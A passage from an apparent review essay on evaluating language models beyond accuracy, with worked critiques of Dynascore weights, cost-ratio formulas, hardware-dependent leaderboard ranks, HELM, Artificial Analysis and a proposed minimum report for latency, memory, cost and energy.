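The sum runs over all five measures, and the rate for performance is 1. By default, performance has a weight of 0.5 and each of the other four measures has a weight of 0.125. Ma and colleagues rejected a more common method, which expresses each measure as a number of standard deviations from the average, because one extreme value can distort it. In two of the three classification tasks, that method would rank the large model T5 below a program that always gives the same answer, largely because T5 uses so much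 memory.

### One near-tie sets the price of memory

Readers can recompute the exchange rate for memory from the published sentiment analysis results. The last column divides the difference in memory between each model and the one below it by their difference in F1.

| Model | F1 | Memory, GB | F1 gap | Memory gap, GB | GB per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.07 | 4.80 | 2.33 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
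| RoBERTa | 73.74 | 4.14 | 0.54 | 4.92 | **9.11** |
| T5 | 73.20 | 9.06 | 2.59 | 7.02 | 2.71 |
| ALBERT | 70.61 | 2.04 | 1.90 | 4.00 | 2.11 |
| BERT | 68.71 | 6.04 | 15.39 | 4.35 | 0.28 |
| FastText | 53.32 | 1.69 | 17.39 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Constant answer | 35.93 | 1.07 | | | |

The average is 2.42 gigabytes per point. RoBERTa and T5 account for 63 percent of it because they are only 0.54 points apart, and dividing by such a small gap gives a large number. Without that pair, the average would be 1.08.

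RoBERTa is more accurate than T5 and uses less than half as much memory, so the pair involves no trade-off between accuracy and memory. ALBERT and BERT don't represent a trade-off either. Ma and colleagues treat such pairs as trade-offs anyway, ignoring the sign of the memory gap so that every model counts in the average. Together, these two pairs supply 77 percent of that average.

Ma and colleagues skip pairs whose performance differs by less than 0.0001. They concede that the threshold can change the ranking and that a higher one might be reasonable, since many test sets are too small to detect even a difference of 0.1. In this table, a threshold of one point would remove only the RoBERTa–T5 pair. Recomputing all the rates without that pair shrinks T5's lead over ALBERT from 0.59 to about 0.01, which makes third place a tie.

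The default weights also make memory count for less than the exchange rate suggests, and in practice memory hardly affects the default ranking. Performance has four times the weight of memory, so a model has to save 9.7 gigabytes, not 2.42, to make up for losing one point of F1.

A larger problem is that the rates reflect the models developers happened to upload, not the trade-offs users would accept. If nobody had submitted T5, the rate would be 0.68 gigabytes per point, and memory would count for more than three times as much in comparisons between the other models. Ma and colleagues present the rates as a starting point that users can adjust through the weights, and warn against comparing Dynascores from different tasks.

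### When users move the weights

In one example, Ma and colleagues shift weight from accuracy to throughput and memory. The published scores are consistent with equal weights on these three measures and none on fairness or robustness. DeBERTa and RoBERTa keep the top two places. FastText, a simple and very fast classifier, rises from last place to third, and T5 drops from third to fifth under the same weights. FastText's speed of 32.5 examples per second, compared with T5's 7.1, outweighs an F1 score almost 20 points lower. A user who needs speed may welcome this result, but one who needs an F1 score of at least 70 percent should set that minimum first, since the weights alone won't enforce it.

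Under the default weights, FastText ranks below a program that gives every text the same label. The program's F1 is 17 points lower, which lowers its Dynascore by 8.7 points relative to FastText's. But its label never changes, so it scores 100 for both fairness and robustness, compared with FastText's 79 and 66. That consistency is useful only in a classifier that takes the text into account, yet the higher scores still add about 5.0 and 3.9 points. With small gains for speed and memory, the program's Dynascore is 57.94, compared with FastText's 57.39.

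### Dividing accuracy by cost

Valdes Gonzalez, whose tests of encoders and hosted models supplied the earlier cost figures, ranks models with a formula that needs no exchange rates:

U = F1 / cost × exp(−latency / τ)

Latency is the median response time, and τ is the user's tolerance for delay. If both are 500 milliseconds, the delay multiplies the score by 0.37. Valdes Gonzalez intends the ratio of F1 to cost as a return on investment, and prefers it to a weighted sum because a sum needs arbitrary weights. DistilBERT, the cheapest model, ranks first on all four datasets at all three tolerances tested.

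The ratio contains a weighting of its own, because halving the cost has the same effect as doubling F1. That can lead to absurd choices when all the costs are small. AG News has four equally common topics, so a program that always answers "sport" has an F1 of 40 percent on that topic and 0 on the other three, for a macro F1 of 10 percent. Suppose it takes 1 millisecond on the machine that ran the encoders, which makes it cost 5.3 cents per million items. With F1 in percent, cost in dollars per million items and τ at 500 milliseconds, the scores are:

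| | Macro F1 | Cost per million | Median latency | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "sport" | 10.0 | $0.053 | 1 ms | **188** |
| DistilBERT | 94.1 | $5.73 | 108 ms | 13.2 |
| RoBERTa | 94.6 | $10.00 | 189 ms | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 87.9 | $276.00 | 411 ms | 0.14 |

The useless program gets the highest score by a factor of 14. The formula can also mislead users who are choosing between good models. DistilBERT's score is twice RoBERTa's, but RoBERTa made about 5,100 fewer mistakes per million items for an extra $4.27. If each mistake costs the support company 50 cents, RoBERTa would save it about $2,550.

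The formula can't be computed when a model's published cost is zero. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) list the cost of models run on their own machine as $0.00 per 1,000 requests, because they count only the added cost of each request. Dividing by zero would give all these models an infinite score, whatever their accuracy.

Valdes Gonzalez uses the Pareto frontier alongside the formula and doesn't offer the formula as a universal measure. But the frontier wouldn't exclude the "sport" program, because it is the cheapest and fastest of all. Requiring a minimum F1 would exclude it.

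Manik and Wang got a similar result when they adjusted their overall scores for latency and memory. Gemma-4-E2B ranked first, ahead of Gemma-4-E4B, although it scored 10.5 points lower and was slower. Its only advantage was lower memory use, which doesn't help a team that handles one request at a time on a card with room for either model.

### From first place to twentieth

Even when the weight on each measure is fixed, a model's rank can depend on the computer that runs it. Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* with search systems, which find the passages in a large collection that best answer a query. They ran four kinds of system on rented machines with one or 16 processor cores, with and without a GPU. One kind, ColBERTv2, had three settings, S, M and L, each examining more candidate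 passages than the one before.

Their accuracy measure is mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the first result is right, 1/2 if the first right result is in second place, and so on down to 1/10, and 0 if none of the top ten is right. The Dynascore had a weight of 0.5 on accuracy and 0.25 each on latency and cost. On XOR-TyDi, a set of questions originally in several languages, there were 24 combinations of system and machine. ColBERTv2-L was the most accurate system, with 47.4 points on every machine:

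| Machine for ColBERTv2-L | Latency | Cost per million queries | Rank out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 cores | 165 ms | $28 | 1 |
| 16 cores and a GPU | 106 ms | $360 | 8 |
| 1 core and a GPU | 121 ms | $412 | 12 |
| 1 core | 1,107 ms | $103 | 20 |

On a single core, the system ranks below BM25, a word-matching method from the 1990s that scores 26.3. The single-core machine also costs more per query than the 16-core one, because each query takes almost seven times as long. A leaderboard that tested every system on one core would have discouraged users from choosing a system that wins on a machine they could easily rent.

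The ranking also depends on the weights. On MS MARCO, a set of web searches, all the ColBERTv2 entries rank above all the others when accuracy has a weight of 0.9. On XOR-TyDi, raising the weight on cost to 0.4 puts a different system, BT-SPLADE-L, in first place by 0.02 points. Using a GPU for ColBERTv2 improves its combined score only when cost has almost no weight.

Santhanam and colleagues favour weighted scores for leaderboards because neither limits nor a frontier can rank every system. They suggest applying limits first where necessary, and measuring each entry on a type of machine that anyone can rent. Published figures were hard to compare without such a rule; for example, two papers reported average latencies of 220 and 691 milliseconds for the same system.

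### Limits for the support company

The support company needs only one model for one task, so it can start with its own limits, whereas a leaderboard has to rank every model for every visitor. Rodrigues and Vas provide suitable figures for three models on CLINC150, a set of short requests sorted into 150 categories, plus some that fit none. Some of the company's messages will likewise belong to none of its teams. The models are a word-count classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa and Claude Haiku 4.5, a hosted model that was given only the list of categories.

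| | Word counts | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all requests | 80.9% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on requests that fit a category | 90.7% | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Share of the other requests recognised | 36.4% | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| Median latency | under 0.1 ms | 2.4 ms | 981 ms |
| p95 latency | under 0.1 ms | not given | 1,787 ms |
| Fees per million requests | none | none | $250 |

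Suppose customers are waiting in a chat window, and the company wants 95 percent of messages sorted within a second for at most $500 a month. Claude Haiku is too slow. RoBERTa's median time is so far below a second that it would almost certainly meet the time limit, even on a slower machine. It is also eight points more accurate than the word-count model, so the company should choose it.

If the messages wait in a queue instead, the company can drop the latency limit, and all three models pass. RoBERTa leads Claude Haiku by 0.6 points, which could be chance (p = 0.24). But this near-tie depends on the mix of requests in the test, 18 percent of which fit no category. If the share is s, the two accuracies are

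RoBERTa: 96.0 − 37.9s percent

Claude Haiku: 89.2 − 3.6s percent

RoBERTa and Claude Haiku get the same share of messages right when about 20 percent fit no category, which is close to the test's 18 percent. If only 5 percent of the company's messages fit no category, RoBERTa gets 94.1 percent right and Claude Haiku 89.0, a difference of about 51,000 messages a month. The company can estimate its own share from the 500 messages it has already labelled. If it must avoid misrouting messages that fit no category, it could also require a model to recognise at least 80 percent of them, which only Claude Haiku does.

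The number of labelled examples is another limit. RoBERTa learned from 15,250 labelled requests, about 100 per category. With five examples per category, a simpler method that looks for the most similar labelled request scored only 64.2 percent. The company's 500 messages are spread over fewer categories, which will help, but it can't count on the published 89.1 percent.

The company may also reorganise its teams, which can create new categories. To test the effect of this, Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 categories into two halves and trained RoBERTa on one. It scored 96.8 percent on that half and 0 on the other. Claude Haiku, given the list of categories for each half, scored 94.3 and 93.9 percent. A company that adds teams every few weeks and can't retrain each time should also require that a model handle new categories without retraining, which would rule out RoBERTa before any comparison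 of accuracy.

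## What evaluations report now and what they should add

The support company could apply its limits only because Rodrigues and Vas had measured accuracy, latency and fees on the same requests. Most shared evaluations cover fewer factors. MLPerf Inference measures speed, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard adds cost to accuracy, and AI Energy Score measures energy. A few projects have tried to cover more factors at once, and some later dropped some measurements.

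### Contests with size limits and standard machines

EfficientQA was a 2020 contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Entrants built systems to answer questions that people had typed into Google. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, describe its four tracks:

- the most accurate system of any size
- the most accurate system under 6 GiB
- the most accurate system under 500 MiB
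- the smallest system with at least 25 percent accuracy

For the three restricted tracks, teams submitted a Docker image, a package containing a program and everything it needs to run. The organisers measured the image's total size on disk, including code, model weights and stored text, so a team couldn't make its system look small by moving knowledge from the weights into a database.

The limits led to different designs. The best systems of any size searched a copy of Wikipedia and passed the relevant passages to a language model. To get under 6 GiB, one team left out pages with fewer than 40 views a month and compressed the rest, without losing accuracy. A team from University College London and Facebook AI built a system that stored pairs of questions and answers and returned the answer to the stored question most similar to the one asked. A version of about 29 megabytes won the track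 for the smallest system.

EfficientQA measured efficiency only by size on disk, which is a poor guide to response time or memory use. Its accuracy metric, exact match, also rejected many correct answers. When human raters checked the answers, almost every system's accuracy rose by 20 to 25 percent, and the 500 MiB track had a different winner.

Other contests measured systems while they ran. Malykh, Artemova and colleagues (2021), in *MOROCCO*, report that entrants to the SustaiNLP contest used up to 20 times less energy than BERT-Base, with scores about two points lower on average. In their own project, teams send in a Docker container, and the testbed runs it on a rented machine with one V100 GPU. It repeats each measurement five times and takes the median. They combine the results into one score:

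fitness = quality × throughput / log(memory in bytes)

The logarithm makes memory almost irrelevant, since a model that needs 8 GB instead of 2 GB can make up for it with 6.5 percent more throughput. The testbed also measures memory with a single text but throughput with batches of 32, so a practitioner who bought a GPU with only the reported memory might not reach the reported throughput.

### HELM

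Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) made the broadest attempt to evaluate models on more than accuracy when it launched HELM in November 2022 with the paper *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. The researchers tested prompted models on 16 core tasks and aimed to apply seven measures to each: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They obtained results for 98 of the 112 combinations of task and measure, or 87.5 percent.

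A year later, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler version because the original HELM was "quite heavyweight". The simpler version ranks models by capability alone.

| Original measure | In HELM Lite | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Kept | |
| Robustness and fairness | Dropped | Scores closely followed accuracy |
| Calibration | Dropped | Many newer hosted models don't provide probabilities |
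| Bias and toxicity | Not covered | Safety was to have a separate benchmark |
| Efficiency | Not part of the ranking | None |

The correlation between accuracy and robustness is a weaker reason for dropping robustness than it looks. HELM measured robustness by slightly altering the test texts. A model that can't answer the original question can seldom answer the altered one, so the two scores will rise together across models that range from poor to excellent. Two models with similar scores on the original texts can still lose different amounts of accuracy when the texts are damaged, as RoBERTa and ModernBERT did in tests by Gupta and colleagues. Liang and colleagues limit their claim about the correlation to the simple measures they used.

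Cost also affected what HELM measured. The original HELM repeated its tests with three choices of examples in the prompt, while HELM Lite used one. HELM Lite also left out a test of search systems, which was very expensive to run.

Stanford CRFM added a safety leaderboard in 2024. Its *HELM Safety* (2024) explains that developers who report safety results generally choose their own narrow set of tests. Other leaderboards covered particular abilities, each ranking models by average score. CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), for example, covers seven Arabic benchmarks.

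Averaging different kinds of score can hide how much models differ on some tasks. Liang and colleagues called the practice dubious for HELM Lite and instead ranked models by how often each one beat the others. Stanford CRFM later averaged five different kinds of task score anyway, for its Long Context leaderboard in September 2025. Models scored between 11 and 18 percent on summarising novels, but between 56 and 88 percent on one question-answering task. Moving from the lowest summarising score to the highest therefore raises a model's average by about 1.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the question-answering task.

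HELM's founders wanted it to be a "living benchmark" with constant updates, and it ran that way for three and a half years. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained it since 1 June 2026, and its leaderboards receive no new evaluations. Practitioners therefore can't use the leaderboards to compare models released since then. The software is still available, so anyone can run its tests, including those for efficiency, bias and toxicity.

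### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis, which publishes the Intelligence Index, also measures the speed of hosted models by sending requests to providers' public services from a Google data centre in the central United States. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* (version 3.0.0, 3 November 2026), every six hours the company sends each service prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, plus a longer task for an AI agent, with several requests in progress at once.

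The results include the time to the first token of the answer (after any hidden reasoning), the time to the complete answer, the share of requests that fail, and how often the provider reuses stored input at a discount.

Output speed is harder to interpret, because Artificial Analysis now divides the number of output tokens by the whole duration of the request. Suppose a service takes 2 seconds to produce its first token and then writes 100 tokens a second. A 2,000-token answer takes 22 seconds, or 91 tokens per second, while a two-token label takes just over 2 seconds, or about 1 token per second. The support company should therefore look at how long the complete answer takes, and at the results for 1,000-token prompts instead of the headline average over all four kinds of request.

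A few very slow requests hardly affect the published figures, because Artificial Analysis takes the median within each run and averages these medians over five days.

A provider that recognised the tests could give them better service than ordinary customers get. Artificial Analysis forbids this, including processing its requests in smaller batches to make them faster. To detect violations, it sends identical requests from accounts that look like an ordinary developer's. It can remove an offending provider from its rankings and publish the reason.

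Artificial Analysis publishes each model's average cost per task in its Intelligence Index. It adds up the charges for each kind of token and weights each evaluation as the index does. This average is much more informative than a price per token, but the index consists largely of long professional, coding and scientific tasks. A model that is expensive on those tasks because it reasons at length may be cheap for sorting messages with reasoning turned off.

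### Model cards

A model card is a document in which a model's developers describe how they trained and evaluated it. Hugging Face's guide *Considerations for model evaluation* recommends using model cards to communicate limitations and bias. It also advises users to consider speed and memory, but discusses these separately from model cards.

Even accuracy scores from different developers are often not comparable. Before building its Long Context leaderboard, Stanford CRFM collected five developers' published results on how well their models handle long texts. Amazon had published none for one of its models. Google had used an internal version of a test that outsiders could not access, and Meta had not said which version of another test it had used. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, found similar problems with developers' scores on the MMLU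 exam questions. They reran the test with the same simple prompts for every model and published all the prompts and answers.

A card written at release also can't include results from later use. *A Discussion on Building Practical NLP Leaderboards* (Santy and Bhattacharya, 2021) suggests that practitioners who test a model in real applications should be able to add their results to its card.

### One task with four sets of needs

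Santy and Bhattacharya use machine translation to show why users of the same task may need different measures.

| Use | What matters besides overall translation quality |
|---|---|
| Translating menus and posts on a phone | Model size, energy use |
| Subtitles for a live video call | Latency, fluency, stability (few confusing changes as the text updates) |
| Conversations with police or in court | Adequacy (the same meaning as the original), interpretability, giving no translation when unsure |
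| Suggestions for a human translator | Latency, diversity of suggestions |

They also estimate how much effort each measure takes:

- **Low:** automatic quality scores, model size, amount of training data, training efficiency and latency.
- **Medium:** robustness, social bias, interpretability and diversity.
- **High:** adequacy, fluency and stability, which need human judges or separate specialised systems.

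These ratings are the two researchers' own estimates, but they help explain what leaderboards leave out. They also imply that adding only the figures that are easy to obtain would help someone choosing a model for a phone much more than someone choosing one for a court, where a mistranslation can do the most harm.

Timing a model takes little effort, but producing a latency figure that others can use takes more, because it requires a realistic load and a full description of the set-up. The list also covers the efficiency of training but not the energy used per translation, which the phone user needs to know.

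### How practitioners choose

Reporting more figures helps only if people use them to choose models. Grynets and colleagues, who work for the software company EPAM, write that most teams choose a model by reading leaderboards and trusting vendors, but they present this as an observation and cite no survey. Most of the researchers Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed relied on recommendations. We can't tell from either source how practitioners in general choose.

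Most of the interviewees wanted to see costs, but this doesn't show that publishing costs would change which model people choose. They may still pick the one a colleague recommended. A website that lists models could test this by showing costs to a random half of its visitors and recording which models each half uses. It would also need to check whether they were still using those models some months later, since trying a model once takes little effort.

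Santy and Bhattacharya recommend studying what users need before settling on new measures, because researchers tend to repeat one another's habits. Until such studies exist, the case for reporting more is that missing figures can cause errors, not that practitioners have been shown to choose better when given more figures.

### A minimum report

The following table lists proposed measures for evaluations to report for each factor. None of the measures is new, and few evaluations will be able to fill in every row.

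| Factor | Quantity | Conditions to state | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | Accuracy, or macro F1 if categories are uneven, with its margin of error | Test set, number of items, prompt, how software reads the answers | Taking a lead due to chance for a real one |
| Kinds of error | Accuracy for each group and category; calibration | Number of items in each; source of the confidences | Assuming that a good average is good for everyone |
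| Unfamiliar inputs | Accuracy on a second, different test set | How the two sets differ | Expecting the test score on new kinds of text |
| Response time | p50, p95 and p99 to the complete answer | Hardware or provider, location, load, text lengths, date | Taking a fast median for a fast service |
| Throughput | Requests per second within a stated latency limit | Hardware, batch size, text lengths | Expecting peak throughput and short waits together |
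| Memory | Peak use while running | Precision, text length, simultaneous requests | Judging memory by the number of active parameters |
| Money | Cost per 1,000 requests, and tokens of each type | Prices and their date, discounts, fixed costs | Comparing models by price per token |
| Energy | Joules per request | Equipment included, load, text lengths | Inferring energy use from price |
| Labelled data | Scores at several training sizes, with their spread | All labels used, number of runs | Choosing by a full-data score when labels are few |
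| Poor labels | Scores with 10 and 20 percent of labels wrong | Kind of error, number of runs | Assuming that equal scores on clean data stay equal |

Results tables should mark each missing value as either "not applicable" or "not measured", because readers should treat the two differently. For example, a learning curve doesn't apply to a model that nobody fine-tunes, but a missing p99 latency means that nobody measured it.

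### What makers can publish and what users must measure

The maker of an open model can fill in most of the table for a few common set-ups. It can publish peak memory at several text lengths, latency on a named GPU, energy per request, and learning curves on public datasets, so that users don't each have to repeat the measurements. The provider of a hosted model can publish its own latency percentiles and the precision of its weights.

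Other figures depend on the user. Only the support company can find out how accurate a model is on its messages, what share of them fit no category, how many of its labels are wrong and what a mistake costs. The latency it gets also depends on where its servers are and when its customers write.

Tests on real work can show much worse results than a system's own reports. Grynets and colleagues used language models to convert database code from one system to another. They checked 216 converted pieces against the original database, and only 108 were demonstrably correct. Checking can also cost more than the work itself. In one of their tests, 1,802 calls to the language models that judged the results cost more than twice as much as converting the files.

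Testing is cheap for the support company, which has 500 labelled messages and so doesn't need a model as a judge. To estimate p99 latency, it could send 10,000 messages at its normal rate of 1.6 a second, which takes about 1.7 hours. About 100 of them would be slower than the p99, enough for a reasonable estimate at that load. With the fees in the earlier worked example, the test would cost $1.50 for the small model, $30 for the medium and $150 for the large. The company should repeat the test at its busiest hour.

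The company should keep evaluating the model after choosing it. Hugging Face distinguishes offline evaluation, which uses a fixed dataset before a model goes into use, from online evaluation, which uses live requests. Online evaluation can reveal periods of slow responses and new kinds of messages, but it can measure accuracy only if someone checks a sample of the answers.

### Figures that age, closed models and the cost of testing

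Latency, memory and cost figures can be useful on a leaderboard if they come with the date and conditions of measurement. Such a figure can still rule out a model that is ten times too slow, despite the common objection that these figures mislead people because they depend on the machine and soon go out of date. They do need care when compared across dates. Artificial Analysis changed its definition of output speed in November 2026, so a figure from October isn't comparable with one from December even if the service stayed the same. Comparisons between models measured on the same machine in the same week tend to last longer than the raw numbers, although the latency tests of BERT showed that new software can speed up some models more than others.

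Accuracy figures have similar problems, but few people think evaluations should stop reporting them. According to Stanford HAI, a review found that 2 percent of the questions in one mathematics test and 42 percent of those in GSM8K were invalid.

Outsiders can't see a closed model's hardware, weights or electricity use, but they can measure what a customer experiences, including response time, failures, token counts and the bill. Memory matters less because the customer doesn't have to supply it. Energy and precision remain hidden unless the provider discloses them. Artificial Analysis requires providers to confirm the precision of their weights on request and tests whether different providers' versions of certain open models are equally accurate, but neither step gives outsiders a figure for energy.

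Extra measurements also take time and money, which small research groups may not have. Even Stanford reduced HELM's tests and then stopped adding results. EfficientQA's way of counting size made extra work for entrants, because the smallest systems couldn't use the standard packages for deep-learning software. Evaluators can reduce the burden by running the models themselves on one type of machine, as both Dynaboard and Malykh et al. did. A small group can also start with the measures that Santy and Bhattacharya rate as low-effort and mark the rest "not measured".

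Better choice of questions can cut the cost of measuring accuracy. Stanford CRFM added a method to HELM that adapts the test to the model, using a formula called the Rasch model:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

The software estimates a model's ability from its answers so far and picks the question that will improve the estimate most. A question's information is p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering it correctly. That is 0.25 for a question the model has an even chance of getting right and 0.09 for one it will get right nine times in ten. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, this adaptive selection came closer to the full test's result than random selection did over the first 200 questions.

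The method requires a difficulty value for each question in advance. CRFM has published these for 22 datasets, but there are none for the support company's messages. The formula also gives each model a single ability score, so it can't show that a model does badly on Polish messages.

Finally, a longer list of measures gives authors more chances to pick one on which their model does well. A fixed list makes this harder because readers can see what was left out. Independent measurement also helps, though some evaluators are more independent than others. CRFM produced its Arabic leaderboard with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model came first. CRFM also turned off reasoning where possible and excluded models that always reason, which may have affected the ranking. It publishes every request and response, so readers can investigate these concerns.

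A shared format would make that kind of checking routine. Evaluators could publish a record for each test item with the model's answer, the correct answer, the latency and the number of tokens of each type. Anyone could then calculate accuracy for a particular group, compare two models item by item, find the p99 latency, or update the cost after a price change. Each file would also need to record the test conditions. Grynets and colleagues' software stores these with every result and blocks comparisons between results from different conditions.

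### Legal duties

The law requires providers to record some of this information, but mostly not to publish it. As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption (Annex XI). A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used. The Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from this duty unless they pose "systemic risk".

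Providers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to different information, listed in Annex XII. It includes the model's tasks, architecture, number of parameters and maximum input size, but not its energy use, latency or running cost. So even if the support company and its provider both comply with the Act's documentation rules, the company may still have to measure response time itself.
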